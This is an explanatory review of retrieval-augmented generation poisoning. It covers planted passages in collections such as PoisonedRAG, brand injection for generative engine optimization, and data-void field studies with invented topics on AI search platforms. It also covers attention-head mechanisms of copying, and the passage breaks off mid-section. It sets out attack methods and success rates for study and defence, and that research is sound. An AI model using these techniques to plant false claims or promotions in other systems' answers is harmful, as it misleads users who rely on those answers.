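# How retrieved text influences a language model's answer: poisoned passages, style and layout in retrieval-augmented generation

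## What does a language model read when it answers from retrieved passages?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component called the retriever selects passages from a document collection or the web. A language model, called the generator, then writes an answer from the question and those passages. Companies use RAG to let a model answer from their own files, and assistants that search the web before replying work the same way.

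Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) gave the method its name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They wanted to address a weakness of language models, which store what they learn in training (their parametric knowledge) in numerical weights that are hard to revise and hard to trace to a source. They connected a small model, BART, to a searchable index of Wikipedia and showed that replacing the index updated the system's knowledge. The weights still contributed, since on one standard set of questions the system answered 11.8% correctly when no retrieved passage contained the answer. But the benefit of RAG depends on the model following the retrieved text, which is also why false text does harm.

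### From document to answer

Suppose that someone asks an assistant which electric kettle to buy, and that the retriever supplies five short passages:

1. A consumer magazine's test of a dozen kettles, with boiling times and a winner from an established manufacturer.
2. A retailer's catalogue page with prices and capacities.
3. An article on limescale and how to remove it.
4. A forum post that praises a kettle from a brand named Quellmar.
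5. A newspaper column on how much electricity kettles use.

Quellmar is an invented brand, so Passage 4 is a poisoned passage, meaning that somebody wrote or altered it to make a model state something false or promote something. Five is a realistic number of passages. *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026), an audit of brand bias in AI search, counted an average of 4.6 sources per answer for GPT, 5.3 for Gemini and 9.0 for Perplexity, and its controlled experiment put five product pages in the prompt.

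Before anyone asks a question, software splits the documents into passages. Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million pieces of 100 words. OpenAI's developer guide, *Retrieval*, gives a default of 800 tokens per passage, with an overlap of 400 between neighbours. (Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes.) A passage can therefore reach the model without the rest of its page. If a later reply in the forum thread points out that no Quellmar company exists, that reply may be in a different passage that the retriever doesn't pick.

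The retriever scores the passages, usually by how close their meaning is to the question, and keeps the few that score highest. A web assistant instead sends a query to a search engine, often worded differently from the user's question. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, put 80 questions to ChatGPT 5.5 Instant 20 times each and recorded its searches. It did not search for the user's exact words in any of the 1,600 runs, and in about 70% of the runs with Chinese questions, it searched only in English.

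The system then turns the selected passages into plain text and joins them to the question. The retrieved context is all of this fetched text, in the order and format in which the model receives it. In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) archived what an agent built on GPT-5.4 received from its search tool. Each call returned five results, each with some metadata and up to 10,000 characters of page text. Of 1,750 archived texts, 93% contained headings written in ordinary characters and 77% contained list markers, so the conversion keeps some of a page's structure, but it loses the fonts, colours and visual design. Other systems pass on less of the page. According to AWS's *Web Search*, the model in Amazon's cloud service gets a title, an address and a snippet for each result. Developers who supply their own passages to Claude can attach a source and a title to each, as Anthropic's *Search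 results* explains.

In the kettle example, the model receives the question, any standing instructions from the developer, and five blocks of text, perhaps with titles and addresses. The magazine's laboratory test and the forum post arrive in the same form.

### What the generator computes

The generator writes its answer one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given all the text so far, selects one and adds it to the end. Multiplying the steps gives the probability of a whole answer *y*:

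p(y | question, passages) = p(y₁ | question, passages) × p(y₂ | question, passages, y₁) × …

Here y₁ is the first token of the answer, y₂ is the second, and the bar means "given". The model samples its answer from this distribution. Nothing in the formula marks a passage as true. A publisher's name or a date is only more tokens in the input, like the claim it accompanies. If the generator gives less weight to the forum post than to the magazine test, the difference must come from its training or from the developer's instructions. Those instructions are also part of the input. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, writes the answer as a function of the question, the retrieved evidence and an instruction prompt.

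The original design of 2020 did attach a weight to each passage. In one of its two versions, the generator computed the probability of an answer for each passage separately, and the system added up the results:

p(y | question) ≈ Σ p(passage | question) × p(y | question, passage)

The first factor in the sum came from the retriever and measured how well a passage matched the question, so a false passage on the topic could score as high as a true one. Many current systems drop this weight and put all the passages into a single input. Luo and Chen (2026), in *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, describe the input to an AI recommender as simply the retrieved pages followed by the user's query.

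A language model samples its answer, so the same input can produce different answers. When Selvam and Ghosh had GPT-5.4 answer a second time from identical transcripts, about one in seven of its decisions on whether to cite a given document changed. A single screenshot of an assistant recommending a non-existent kettle is therefore weak evidence of how often it would do so.

Some models retrieve text in several rounds before they answer. OpenAI's current guide for developers, *Web search*, recommends the reasoning model GPT-6 Astra for questions that need several sources, since it can refine its searches as it reads the results, and warns that such requests may take several minutes. More searching also brings in more text. In the data of Jiang and colleagues, ChatGPT 5.5 Instant ran 1.5 queries per answer on average, got back about 23 pages and cited 6.5. The older 5.4 Thinking setting ran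 nearly 12 queries over three rounds, got back about 74 pages and cited 8. The comparison is rough, because the Thinking setting answered only 30 questions and the citation counts include supporting pages that the user may not see listed. The formula still applies to these research agents, with a longer list of passages after each round, but a brand name that turns up in the first round can now become a search term in the second.

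### Two separate failures

The person buying a kettle gets bad advice from passage 4 only if the retriever supplies the passage and the generator adopts it, which means stating its claim or recommendation as its own. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), an early study of such attacks, calls these the retrieval condition and the generation condition. A passage can meet one without meeting the other. The generator might receive the forum post and leave Quellmar out of the answer, or the retriever might never find a post that the generator would have adopted.

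The chance of harm is the product of two probabilities:

P(harm) = P(retrieved) × P(adopted | retrieved)

If the forum post enters the retrieved context in 40 of every 100 conversations about kettles, and the generator recommends Quellmar in half of those, then 20 of the 100 conversations produce the bad advice (0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2). Halving either rate would halve that number. The result could also be 0.2 if the retriever always supplied the post and the generator adopted it one time in five, but a developer would then have a different component to repair.

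*Characterizing Adversarial GEO via Implicit Brand Injection* (Kriplani and Wang, 2026) provides data for checking this arithmetic, with mentions in place of recommendations. Its benchmark consists of ordinary informational articles, each with a single added mention of an invented brand. Rates were highest when the brand suited the article's subject and the questions stayed close to the article's content. In that condition, the retriever placed the relevant passage in its top ten for 82.2% of questions, and GPT-5-mini mentioned the brand in 75.9% of those cases. The product of the two rates is 62.4%, close to the measured 62.7% of all answers that mentioned the brand.

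The simple product ignores the possibility that the model makes the false statement without having seen the passage. For an invented brand, this almost never happens. When Luo and Chen asked for product recommendations with no pages in the prompt, the invented brands appeared in 5 of 1,680 answers. When the prompt included the unaltered pages, the brands appeared in none of 275. But the model may have learned a popular misconception in training and would then repeat it whatever the retriever supplied. A study of false claims therefore needs a comparison run without the poisoned passage, to separate the errors the passage causes from those the model would make anyway.

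Many experiments measure only one of the two factors. Luo and Chen alter pages that a search engine has already returned, which fixes P(retrieved) at 1. Their results show what a model does with a retrieved poisoned page, but they don't measure how often a real page of that kind would be retrieved.

### Claims, instructions and training data

The forum post about Quellmar contains a claim about the world. A passage can also contain an embedded instruction to the model, for instance to disregard the other passages. Security researchers call this second kind of attack indirect prompt injection. The two kinds require different defences. A developer can try to train a model never to follow instructions in retrieved text, but a model that obeyed this rule perfectly could still recommend the Quellmar kettle, because the post contains no instructions. Kriplani and Wang likewise point out that defences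 that separate instructions from data do not directly address a passage that only mentions a brand. The generator also cannot simply ignore claims in retrieved text as it might ignore commands, because the retriever fetched the text for its claims.

In training data poisoning, an attacker plants manipulated examples in the data a model learns from, and the effect stays in the model's weights regardless of which passages are retrieved later. A poisoned passage, by contrast, affects an answer only when the retriever supplies it, without changing the weights. It stops influencing new answers once it is removed from the collection or search index. The same forum post could do both kinds of damage if a later model were trained on it.

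The literature does not use consistent terms for these attacks. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) defines poisoning as an attack during training, but it lists "knowledge base poisoning" of RAG systems under indirect prompt injection, even though a poisoned passage may contain no instruction. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead sorts attacks by where they enter the pipeline. It classes planted passages separately from instructions delivered through retrieved text, and leaves out attacks that involve only the user's prompt or the model's weights.

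### What studies count

Studies of retrieved text report four main outcomes, which are easy to confuse because all of them come as percentages.

| Outcome | In the kettle example | A study that measures it |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved | The forum post is in the retrieved context | Kriplani and Wang: share of questions with the passage in the top ten |
| Cited | The answer links to the forum post | Selvam and Ghosh: whether, and how often, an answer cites a document |
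| Mentioned | The name Quellmar appears in the answer | Kriplani and Wang: share of answers containing the brand name |
| Adopted | The answer recommends a Quellmar kettle | Zou and colleagues: share of questions that get the attacker's chosen answer |

An answer can cite the forum post to dismiss it, or recommend the Quellmar kettle without linking to the post. Selvam and Ghosh accordingly describe their measure as "visible credit, not reliance". According to OpenAI's documentation, a model often consults more pages than it cites, so a list of citations is an incomplete record of what the model read. Whether a mention counts as adoption also depends on the method of counting. Luo and Chen count a model as fooled when its answer names the invented brand, a test that would by itself include warnings about the brand. When they checked, the name was in the list of recommendations in 99% of the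 fooled cases.

The choice of outcome can greatly change the headline figure. Kriplani and Wang's single experiment with GPT-5-mini yields 82.2% (retrieved), 75.9% (mentioned, if retrieved), 62.7% (mentioned, over all questions) and 45.3% (recommended, over all questions). Someone who mistook the second and fourth figures for results from two different models would conclude that one was far more gullible. Studies also differ in how many sources compete. *What Gets Cited* (Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar, 2026) examines generative engine optimization (GEO), the editing of web pages so that AI systems cite or recommend them more often. It gave each model exactly two sources and recorded which one the model cited first. A source that wins half of such contests might win far fewer against nine rivals. NIST calls results in this field "routinely incomparable" because papers rest on different assumptions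 and methods. The safest comparisons are between results from the same study that differ in only one condition.

Such comparisons usually use percentage points or odds ratios. Percentage points measure the difference between two percentages, so a rise from 40% to 50% is ten points. An odds ratio is the odds of an outcome under one condition divided by its odds under another, so a ratio of 1 means no difference. The odds are the chance that the outcome happens divided by the chance that it does not.

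An odds ratio gives little idea of the change in percentage points unless you know the starting level. Going from 50% to 75% triples the odds (from 1 to 3), and so does going from 90% to about 96% (from 9 to 27), although the first change is 25 points and the second about 6. Vishwakarma and colleagues report several ratios above 10,000, which arise when a model cites one version first in nearly every trial, and they treat these as decisive wins rather than precise quantities.

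## How does an unreliable passage reach the model?

To reach the model from a company's own document collection, a false passage has to match the question closely enough for the retriever to pick it. On the web, it has to appear in a search engine's results, which include many pages that almost anyone could have written.

### How a retriever scores a passage

Most RAG systems compare texts using embeddings. An embedding is a vector (a list of numbers) that a neural network computes from a piece of text. Developers train the network so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The system computes a vector for every passage in advance. When a question arrives, it computes the question's vector and returns the passages whose vectors point in the most similar directions.

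The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

The dot product q · p is the sum of the products of matching entries in the question vector q and the passage vector p. |q| and |p| are the lengths of the two vectors. The score is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If every vector has length 1, the denominator is 1 and the score is simply q · p.

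Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose that the question "Which electric kettle is best?" has the vector (0.8, 0.6). The consumer magazine's accurate test has the vector (0.6, 0.8), and the forum post praising the non-existent Quellmar kettle has (0.8, 0.6). All three have length 1, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The scores are then:

- magazine test: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96
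- forum post: 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 1.00

The false passage ranks first. This could easily happen in practice, since the magazine article might spend half its length on test methods while the forum post discusses only which kettle is best. The score measures what a passage is about, not whether it is true. If somebody replaced the winner's name in the magazine article with Quellmar and changed nothing else, the article's vector would shift a little, but nothing in the formula would move it away from the question's vector for being false.

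Older retrievers that match words have the same gap. BM25, the standard one, raises a passage's score for each word it shares with the question, and raises it more for rare words.

The retriever keeps a fixed number of passages from the top of the list, so only the order of the scores matters. In this example, a retriever that keeps one passage would supply only the forum post, and one that keeps two would supply both passages. If the collection contained nothing else about kettles, the forum post would come first even with a score of 0.5.

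### Planting passages in a private collection

PoisonedRAG (Zou et al., USENIX Security 2025) exploits this gap with an attack that meets both the retrieval and generation conditions. Planting five texts for each target question, in collections of millions, made the systems give the attacker's chosen answer about 90% of the time. The size of the collection gave little protection because the planted texts only had to outrank the few passages closest to the target question.

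That result assumes that the attacker can add texts to the collection and knows the target questions beforehand. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, object that the first assumption is often unrealistic for private or curated collections. It is more plausible where a company indexes text from outsiders, such as customers' support messages.

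How well such an attack works also depends on the rest of the system. In *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026) tested all 432 combinations of two question sets, three retrievers, three numbers of passages, two passage lengths, two amounts of overlap, three database arrangements and two generators, the open models Llama 4 Scout and gpt-oss-120b. The questions were 100 matched pairs from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, and MS MARCO, which uses web passages.

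The choice of retriever made the largest difference to whether a poisoned passage reached the model. On average, a retriever that follows connections between related documents supplied the poisoned passage about 17 percentage points less often than BM25 did, and an embedding retriever about 4 points less often. Both alternatives helped much more on MS MARCO than on HotpotQA. BM25 may look worse here than it would elsewhere, because it ranks passages by matching words and every planted passage repeated the wording of its question. A differently worded attack might narrow the gap or reverse it.

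Retrieving five passages instead of two raised the chance of including a poisoned one by about 9 points. A longer list also has room for more true passages, so wrong answers don't necessarily increase by the same amount. Pereira and colleagues found that retrieving more passages made the attack more successful mainly with the weaker retrievers.

Passage splitting had no consistent effect, but the experiment tested only passages of 512 and 768 tokens, with overlaps of 64 and 100. Each planted text was also a self-contained paragraph, so the experiment did not test what happens when splitting separates a false claim from a correction further down the page, as in the kettle thread.

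The attack's success also depended on what happened after retrieval. Adding a second database with clean copies of the documents lowered the success rate by about 4 points, and poisoning that database too raised it by about 6. Replacing Llama 4 Scout with gpt-oss-120b raised the success rate by 17 points, more than any change of retriever did. Llama 4 Scout declined to answer more often, which accounts for some of the difference.

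### Who can write the pages that a web search returns?

On the open web, an attacker needs access only to a page that the search returns, not to anyone's collection. To count how many such pages are open to outsiders, Luo and Chen collected ten pages for each of 225 Chinese product queries from a live search in April 2026 and sorted them by who can publish on the site. Editorial sites, such as staffed media and brands' own websites, require institutional authority. Commercial sites admit sellers, who must fill in a fixed format. Any account holder can write on sites with user-generated content, such as forums, question sites and blog platforms.

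| Place in the search results | User-generated | Editorial | Commercial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 52.4% | 19.1% | 28.4% |
| 2nd | 25.3% | 20.9% | 53.8% |
| 3rd | 23.6% | 26.2% | 50.2% |
| 4th to 10th | 18.7% | 20.0% | 61.3% |
| All ten | 23.2% | 20.6% | 56.2% |

User-generated pages made up less than a quarter of all results but more than half of the first-ranked results, and 74% of the queries had at least one such page in the top three. Luo and Chen attribute this to search engines ranking a forum page partly on the whole forum's reputation, even though a stranger may have written the text. In the kettle example, the post about Quellmar benefits from years of honest posts by other people.

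The user-generated shares are minimums, because Luo and Chen classified 63 sites by hand and counted every other site as commercial. If all the unclassified sites were user-generated, user-generated sites would hold 66.7% of first places. The figures also describe a filtered list, because they removed video platforms and poor-quality pages before taking the first ten. Shopping queries may also attract more forum pages than other kinds of queries, such as legal ones.

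Research agents that run dozens of searches for one question still draw on user-generated content. Zhang and colleagues gave 176 questions in 11 topic groups to three open research agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. All three used Google results and GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024. Between 16.7% and 23.4% of the pages they retrieved came from eight large platforms with user-generated content, and more than half of those pages came from Reddit.

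The agents also retrieved some of the same pages for different questions. Zhang and colleagues called a page recurring if an agent retrieved it for at least two questions in the same topic group. STORM retrieved 163 recurring user-generated pages, Co-STORM 54 and OmniThink 40. OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group about comparing products. STORM and Co-STORM shared 37 recurring pages, so a false claim on one of them could reach users of both systems.

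The number of recurring user-generated pages varied with the subject. In STORM, questions about cancelling a cable subscription produced 48, while questions about weight-loss supplements produced one, perhaps because health authorities dominate those results. Zhang and colleagues chose topics on which people seek advice from other users, so the figures don't describe web searches in general. Many questions within a group were also rewordings of one another, so some overlap was to be expected. Even so, the agents' varied searches spread the risk less widely than one would expect from so many searches.

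For commercial research agents, the researchers could see only the citations. User-generated pages made up 12.1% of the 5,157 citations from Gemini Deep Research but only 0.4% (3 of 748) of those from OpenAI's equivalent. The citations don't show whether OpenAI's agent retrieves fewer of these pages or reads them without citing them.

Luo and Chen edited saved copies of search results, and Zhang and colleagues altered text only as it passed from the search engine to the agent, so neither team changed a live page.

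### Data voids

A data void is a search topic with little or no reliable text. A search on it may still return the closest matches, so a single unreliable page can dominate the results without having to outrank a reliable one.

The BBC's Thomas Germain described filling such a void in early 2026 in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*. He published an article on his personal website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, put himself first, and cited an invented championship as evidence. Google and ChatGPT were repeating the claim within 24 hours, he says in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. Claude was not fooled, according to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026). Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* pointed out that Google's search-trend data for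 the topic is a flat line, so hardly anyone had been looking for such a ranking. The subject was harmless, and the real colleagues on the list had agreed to appear. The stunt shows that a single page can be enough to influence an answer, but not how often this happens.

Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) measured that frequency in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*. They invented 56 topics in business, health, law, politics and technology and published one page about each, such as an explanation of why small aircraft at a real air show were all red. After 25 days, they asked ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about every topic in a neutral, an enthusiastic and a sceptical tone, which produced 504 answers.

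The planted content appeared in 31% of the answers. The assistant cited the page in 144 answers, used its content without a link in 5, and only listed it among the sources in 7. Of the 149 answers that cited or used the content, 40 (26.8%) included a warning or expressed doubt. The other 109, or 22% of all answers, repeated the invented material without any caution.

Where the page was hosted mattered most. The researchers compared an established website, new sites whose pages they had submitted to Google, and new sites they left for search engines to find. The table gives the share of answers that contained the planted content.

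| Visibility of the site | Gemini | ChatGPT | Sonar Pro | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (20 topics) | 78% | 38% | 52% | 56% |
| Medium (21 topics) | 14% | 43% | 30% | 29% |
| Low (15 topics) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

P(retrieved) may well have been zero for the low-visibility pages, because a search engine cannot return a page it has not found. The zeros therefore probably do not mean that the assistants judged these pages and rejected them. The other two rows are harder to compare because the sites differed in age, hosting and existing links. The established site also had a large advantage with Gemini but none with ChatGPT.

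The features of the planted pages had no detectable effect. Before the field study, Guerra and colleagues had found that, for a set of difficult research questions, ChatGPT retrieved and cited pages with features such as statistics and citations at higher rates. They then added five such features to 46 of the planted pages and none to the other 10. A statistical test ruled out a doubling or halving of the odds, but a smaller effect remains possible, particularly with only ten pages in one group. Such features may not matter much when there is almost nothing else to retrieve.

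The planted page came up most often when the void involved an invented claim about a recent event, and least often when the question presupposed a conspiracy. The researchers suggest that search engines favour fresh pages and that loaded questions trigger the assistants' safeguards, but they tested neither explanation. Much of the variation came from the individual topics and remained unexplained.

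Changing the tone of a question had little effect on how often planted content reached the answer. It appeared in 34% of answers to enthusiastic questions, 31% for neutral ones and 28% for sceptical ones, differences that could be due to chance. Tone had a clearer effect on warnings, which accompanied 41% of the planted content in answers to sceptical questions, compared with 16% for neutral ones. In a smaller follow-up, the researchers added some of the page's own vocabulary to the neutral questions, and planted content appeared in 39% of the answers, up from 31%, as would be expected when passages are retrieved by similarity to the question.

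All these rates apply to people who already ask about the invented thing. Guerra and colleagues assumed that a user had met the term or claim somewhere else, perhaps in a forum or a group chat, and then asked an assistant about it. A question like "Is the Quellmar kettle any good?" falls into a data void, whereas many real pages answer "Which kettle should I buy?"

To limit harm, the researchers discarded ideas that could hurt someone who came across them, avoided medical advice that a reader could act on, and named no real people in the pages. They did not promote the pages and took them offline after the study.

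### Invented topics on ten AI search platforms

In a larger field study, *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) followed planted posts from day to day. They first asked ten Chinese and English-language AI search platforms 120 ordinary questions and collected 17,211 citations. Citations were much more concentrated on some platforms than on others, with twenty sites accounting for 70.8% of those from Baidu's Wenxin but only 20.5% of those from DeepSeek. Of the ten sites that each platform cited most, an average of 8.2 let ordinary users publish. This figure counts sites, so it doesn't mean that ordinary users wrote 82% of the cited pages.

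In April 2026 the team posted 27 articles on sites of this kind about three topics: an invented engineering concept, an opinion in a real debate about programmers' jobs, and an invented keyboard. The articles contained distinctive names and figures that had never appeared before, so the researchers could recognise them in answers. Over the first week, 17.5% of 1,004 answers cited one of the articles, and 7.5% repeated a distinctive detail.

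Eight of the ten platforms cited the invented concept within seven days, but only three cited the opinion and only three cited the keyboard. The opinion had to compete with a great deal of existing text, so its lower count fits the idea of a data void. The keyboard did not exist outside the planted articles, but questions about what to buy also bring up real products. Liu and colleagues don't claim to have separated these causes. They also report much higher rates, including 93.7% for the concept on Grok, but these count only answers from the day a platform first cited an article onward, so they leave out earlier days and platforms that never cited one.

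The researchers then repeated the test with ten more invented topics, among them a bookstore, a toy and a television programme, and published three posts about each. This time 32.4% of 2,100 answers cited a post and 28.8% repeated a distinctive detail. Depending on the topic, between zero and eight platforms cited the posts. The only topic with no citations was an aroma storage box, apparently because the platforms misread or rewrote its name and their searches led to other pages. DeepSeek did not cite posts about any of these ten topics or the three in the first round.

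The overall rate is close to the 31% that Guerra and colleagues found, but this is largely a coincidence, because one study published one page per topic and the other published three pages per topic, on different sites and for different assistants. Together, the results suggest that the BBC case was not a fluke, though the failures suggest that an invented topic won't always get through to an assistant.

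The choice of site also mattered in five further tests. The researchers wrote matched articles about little-visited travel destinations and put one on a site that AI platforms often cite and the other on a site they rarely or never cite. The article on the often-cited site was the first to show up in every test. In one test, even 40 articles on a self-hosted blog went a week without a citation. Germain's single article on a personal site did far better, but nobody else had written about his subject, whereas the destinations were real places.

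Liu and colleagues used only low-risk topics, deleted the posts from their own accounts and reported their findings to all ten platforms. For one part of the study, they paid a commercial GEO provider to publicise an invented imaging technique. Doubao, ByteDance's assistant, cited one of the provider's posts within an hour of delivery. These posts were on other people's accounts, so the researchers could only ask for their removal.

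A chatbot can keep citing a page for days after the page is deleted. The team deleted the first 27 articles after eleven days and kept asking questions. Citations fell, but Doubao still cited the articles about the invented concept on each of the next four days, probably from stored copies or an outdated index.

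## What happens inside the model when it repeats a passage?

A model has to copy the invented brand's name from the forum post to recommend a Quellmar kettle. A small share of a model's components does most of this copying. Researchers can study those components only in models whose internal values they can read, so the evidence comes from open models, most of which are much smaller than everyday assistants.

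### How attention moves information

A language model represents each token as a vector, which it revises in a series of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token's vector separately. Researchers commonly think the feed-forward parts store most parametric knowledge. The attention part consists of many heads working in parallel. Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 Meta model used in several of the studies below, has 1,024 heads across all its layers.

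A head computes three vectors from each token: a query, a key and a value. (This query is not the user's question.) The head compares the current token's query *q* with the key *k* of every token so far and turns the results into weights:

wⱼ = exp(q · kⱼ / √d) / Σᵢ exp(q · kᵢ / √d)

Here *d* is the number of entries in each vector. The weights are positive and add up to 1. The head multiplies each token's value vector by its weight, adds the results and passes the sum to the current token. If a head puts a weight of 0.9 on the word "Quellmar" in passage 4, that word's value vector dominates the sum unless the vector is very small. As with the retriever's score, the formula has no term for whether the text is true.

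### Induction heads and retrieval heads

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) described a mechanism that continues repeated sequences. If token A came right before token B earlier in the text, and A appears again, an induction head makes B more likely to come next. Suppose the model splits "Quellmar" into the tokens "Quell" and "mar". A head in an earlier layer adds information about the preceding token to each token's vector, so the vector for "mar" in the forum post records that "Quell" came before it. When the answer reaches "Quell", the induction head finds this record, puts most of its attention weight on "mar" and raises that token's probability.

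The rule works for any A and B, so it works for a brand the model has never encountered. Olsson and colleagues tested for induction heads with repeated sequences of random tokens. They also found heads that complete looser patterns, where the earlier text is only similar to the current text. Their evidence is strongest in small models, where removing induction heads greatly reduced the models' ability to use earlier text, and is mostly correlational in large models.

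Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for heads that copy over long distances. They hid a sentence (the "needle") in a long, unrelated text and asked a question that only the needle answered. A head counts as copying a token if the model outputs a token from the needle while the head's largest weight is on that same token in the needle. Each head then gets a retrieval score:

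retrieval score(h) = |g_h ∩ k| / |k|

In this formula, *k* is the set of tokens in the needle and *g_h* is the set of tokens that head *h* copied. A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. The researchers averaged the score over about 600 tests per model, using texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens.

Between 45% and 73% of attention heads scored zero, and about 3% to 6% scored above 0.1, the threshold for a retrieval head. Chat models had largely the same retrieval heads as their base models. These copying heads therefore form while a model learns to predict ordinary text, before it is trained as an assistant.

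To test whether these heads matter, Wu and colleagues masked them, removing their contribution while the rest of the model ran as usual. With the top 50 masked (about 5% of the total), every model's score on the needle test fell below 50 out of 100. Masking 50 random heads lowered scores far less. One needle described eating a sandwich in Dolores Park as the best thing to do in San Francisco. With some retrieval heads masked, the model mentioned the sandwich but left out the park. With all of them masked, it fluently recommended the Golden Gate Bridge instead.

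Masking retrieval heads hurt performance mainly on tasks that required looking back at the text. On questions about recent news articles, it lowered the answer score of Mistral-7B, another open model, by 9.2% to 23.1%. On standard tests, masking made little difference when the model answered immediately from memory, but it hurt performance when the model reasoned step by step, because each step refers back to the question and earlier reasoning.

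More recent models show the same pattern. In *HeadMem*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) selected heads that attended from the words of a question to its answer in a long text. They then compared the damage from masking those heads with the damage from masking random heads in the same layers.

| Model | Heads masked | Score with no masking | Selected heads masked | Random heads masked (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
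| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 | 82.5 | 54.4 | 79.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64 | 82.5 | 7.1 | 48.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16 | 71.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |

In the Llama model, the selected heads behaved much like induction heads. When a word in the question also appeared in the text, they put about 9% of that word's attention on the token right after the match, compared with 0.4% for other heads. For a question about kettles, such heads would attend to the token after "kettle" in each passage, including the forum post. Qwen's heads instead attended to the matching word itself.

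Different tests identify different attention heads as retrieval heads. In *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue that a test of exact copying misses heads that find relevant text without repeating it word for word. They scored each head in Llama-3.1-8B by how much attention it directed from the question to relevant documents. Only 8 of their top 32 heads were also in the top 32 on the copying test. Masking their set almost eliminated performance on the needle-in-a-haystack test, while masking the copying set reduced it much less.

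The set of active heads also changes as the model writes. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) recorded which heads were copying at each token of an answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, an average of 13 heads were active at a time, but 238 were active at some point. Of the heads active at either of two neighbouring tokens, only 28% on average were active at both. In the four other models, this overlap was between 32% and 51%.

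Masking the heads active at each moment did more damage than masking the same number of heads with the best average scores. This was expected, because the researchers had chosen exactly the heads attending to the token the model was about to write. As they masked more of these heads, others started copying in their place, including several with high average scores, but accuracy on the needle test still fell from 100% to zero once 20 heads were masked. The same pattern appeared on HotpotQA with a looser definition of retrieval. Switching off a fixed list of heads would therefore be an unreliable way to stop a model from copying false claims, and it would also stop the model from using true ones.

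### Competing evidence for the next word

Each attention head and each feed-forward part adds its output to a running total. At the end, the model converts this total into a score for every possible next token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Because the outputs are added together, the model's memory and a retrieved passage can raise the scores of different tokens at the same time.

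Suppose that someone asks at what temperature water boils at sea level, and that a retrieved forum post claims 90°C. The model's memory adds 2 to the score of "100", and the post adds 3 to the score of "90". If these are the only candidates, the probability of the false answer is

p("90") = e³ / (e³ + e²) = 20.1 / 27.5 ≈ 73%

If the post adds only 1 instead of 3, the probability becomes

p("90") = e¹ / (e¹ + e²) = 2.7 / 10.1 ≈ 27%

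The memory is equally strong in both cases. The odds depend only on the difference between the two scores, and each extra point of difference multiplies them by about 2.7. In the second case, a model that samples its answers would still give the false one in about a quarter of conversations. Many laboratory experiments instead always take the highest-scoring token, so the same modest change inside the model would turn a false answer in every run into a correct one in every run.

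The numbers are made up, and real contributions don't separate so neatly, because later layers respond to what earlier ones have added. But there is evidence that the two sources compete. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Knowledge Utilization Mechanisms in LLM-based Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, studied Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They gave the models passages containing the correct answer, and copies with a wrong answer in its place, and tracked the attention between the answer in the passage and the end of the prompt, where the model starts to respond. This attention began to rise about a quarter of the way through the layers and fell again in the last quarter.

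Wang and colleagues divide the process into four stages. The model refines its representation of the passage, links it to the question, carries the answer forward and, in the deepest layers, combines it with competing knowledge from memory. These stages are the researchers' interpretation of attention patterns, and they checked it with a second measure based on gradients (how much a small internal change would affect the output). They also identified neurons associated with either memory or the passage, and switching these off shifted the models' reliance from one source to the other.

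### Copying is easier to induce than recall

In *To Copy or Not to Copy*, Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) tried to switch three small open models between repeating a passage and answering from memory. The models were Gemma2-2B, T5Gemma-2B and OLMo-2-1B, which have one to two billion parameters.

They began with facts covering 27 kinds of relation, such as the continent a place is on or the city where somebody died. For each fact, they chose a wrong answer and had GPT-5-mini write two sentences of 12 to 16 words containing it. The relevant sentence stated the wrong answer as a fact about the subject, and the irrelevant one mentioned it in an unrelated context. For Elkhorn Ridge, which is in Antarctica, the relevant sentence placed it in the Americas and the irrelevant one was about gardening in the Americas. The full set had 7,642 items.

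The researchers ran these sentences through each model and recorded its activations, the vectors inside it, at a chosen layer and token. They averaged the activations for each type of sentence and subtracted one average from the other:

v = average(irrelevant) − average(relevant)

The result is a direction in the model's internal space that separates text the model should ignore from text that answers the question. During a later run, the researchers added a multiple of this vector to the activations:

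new activation = old activation + αv

A positive α makes the passage look irrelevant to the rest of the model, which should bring back the remembered answer. A negative α makes even a vague sentence look like an answer to copy.

The tests used questions from two standard collections, PopQA and EntityQuestions. The researchers kept only questions that a model answered correctly from memory but for which it repeated a wrong answer when an authoritative-sounding sentence supplied one.

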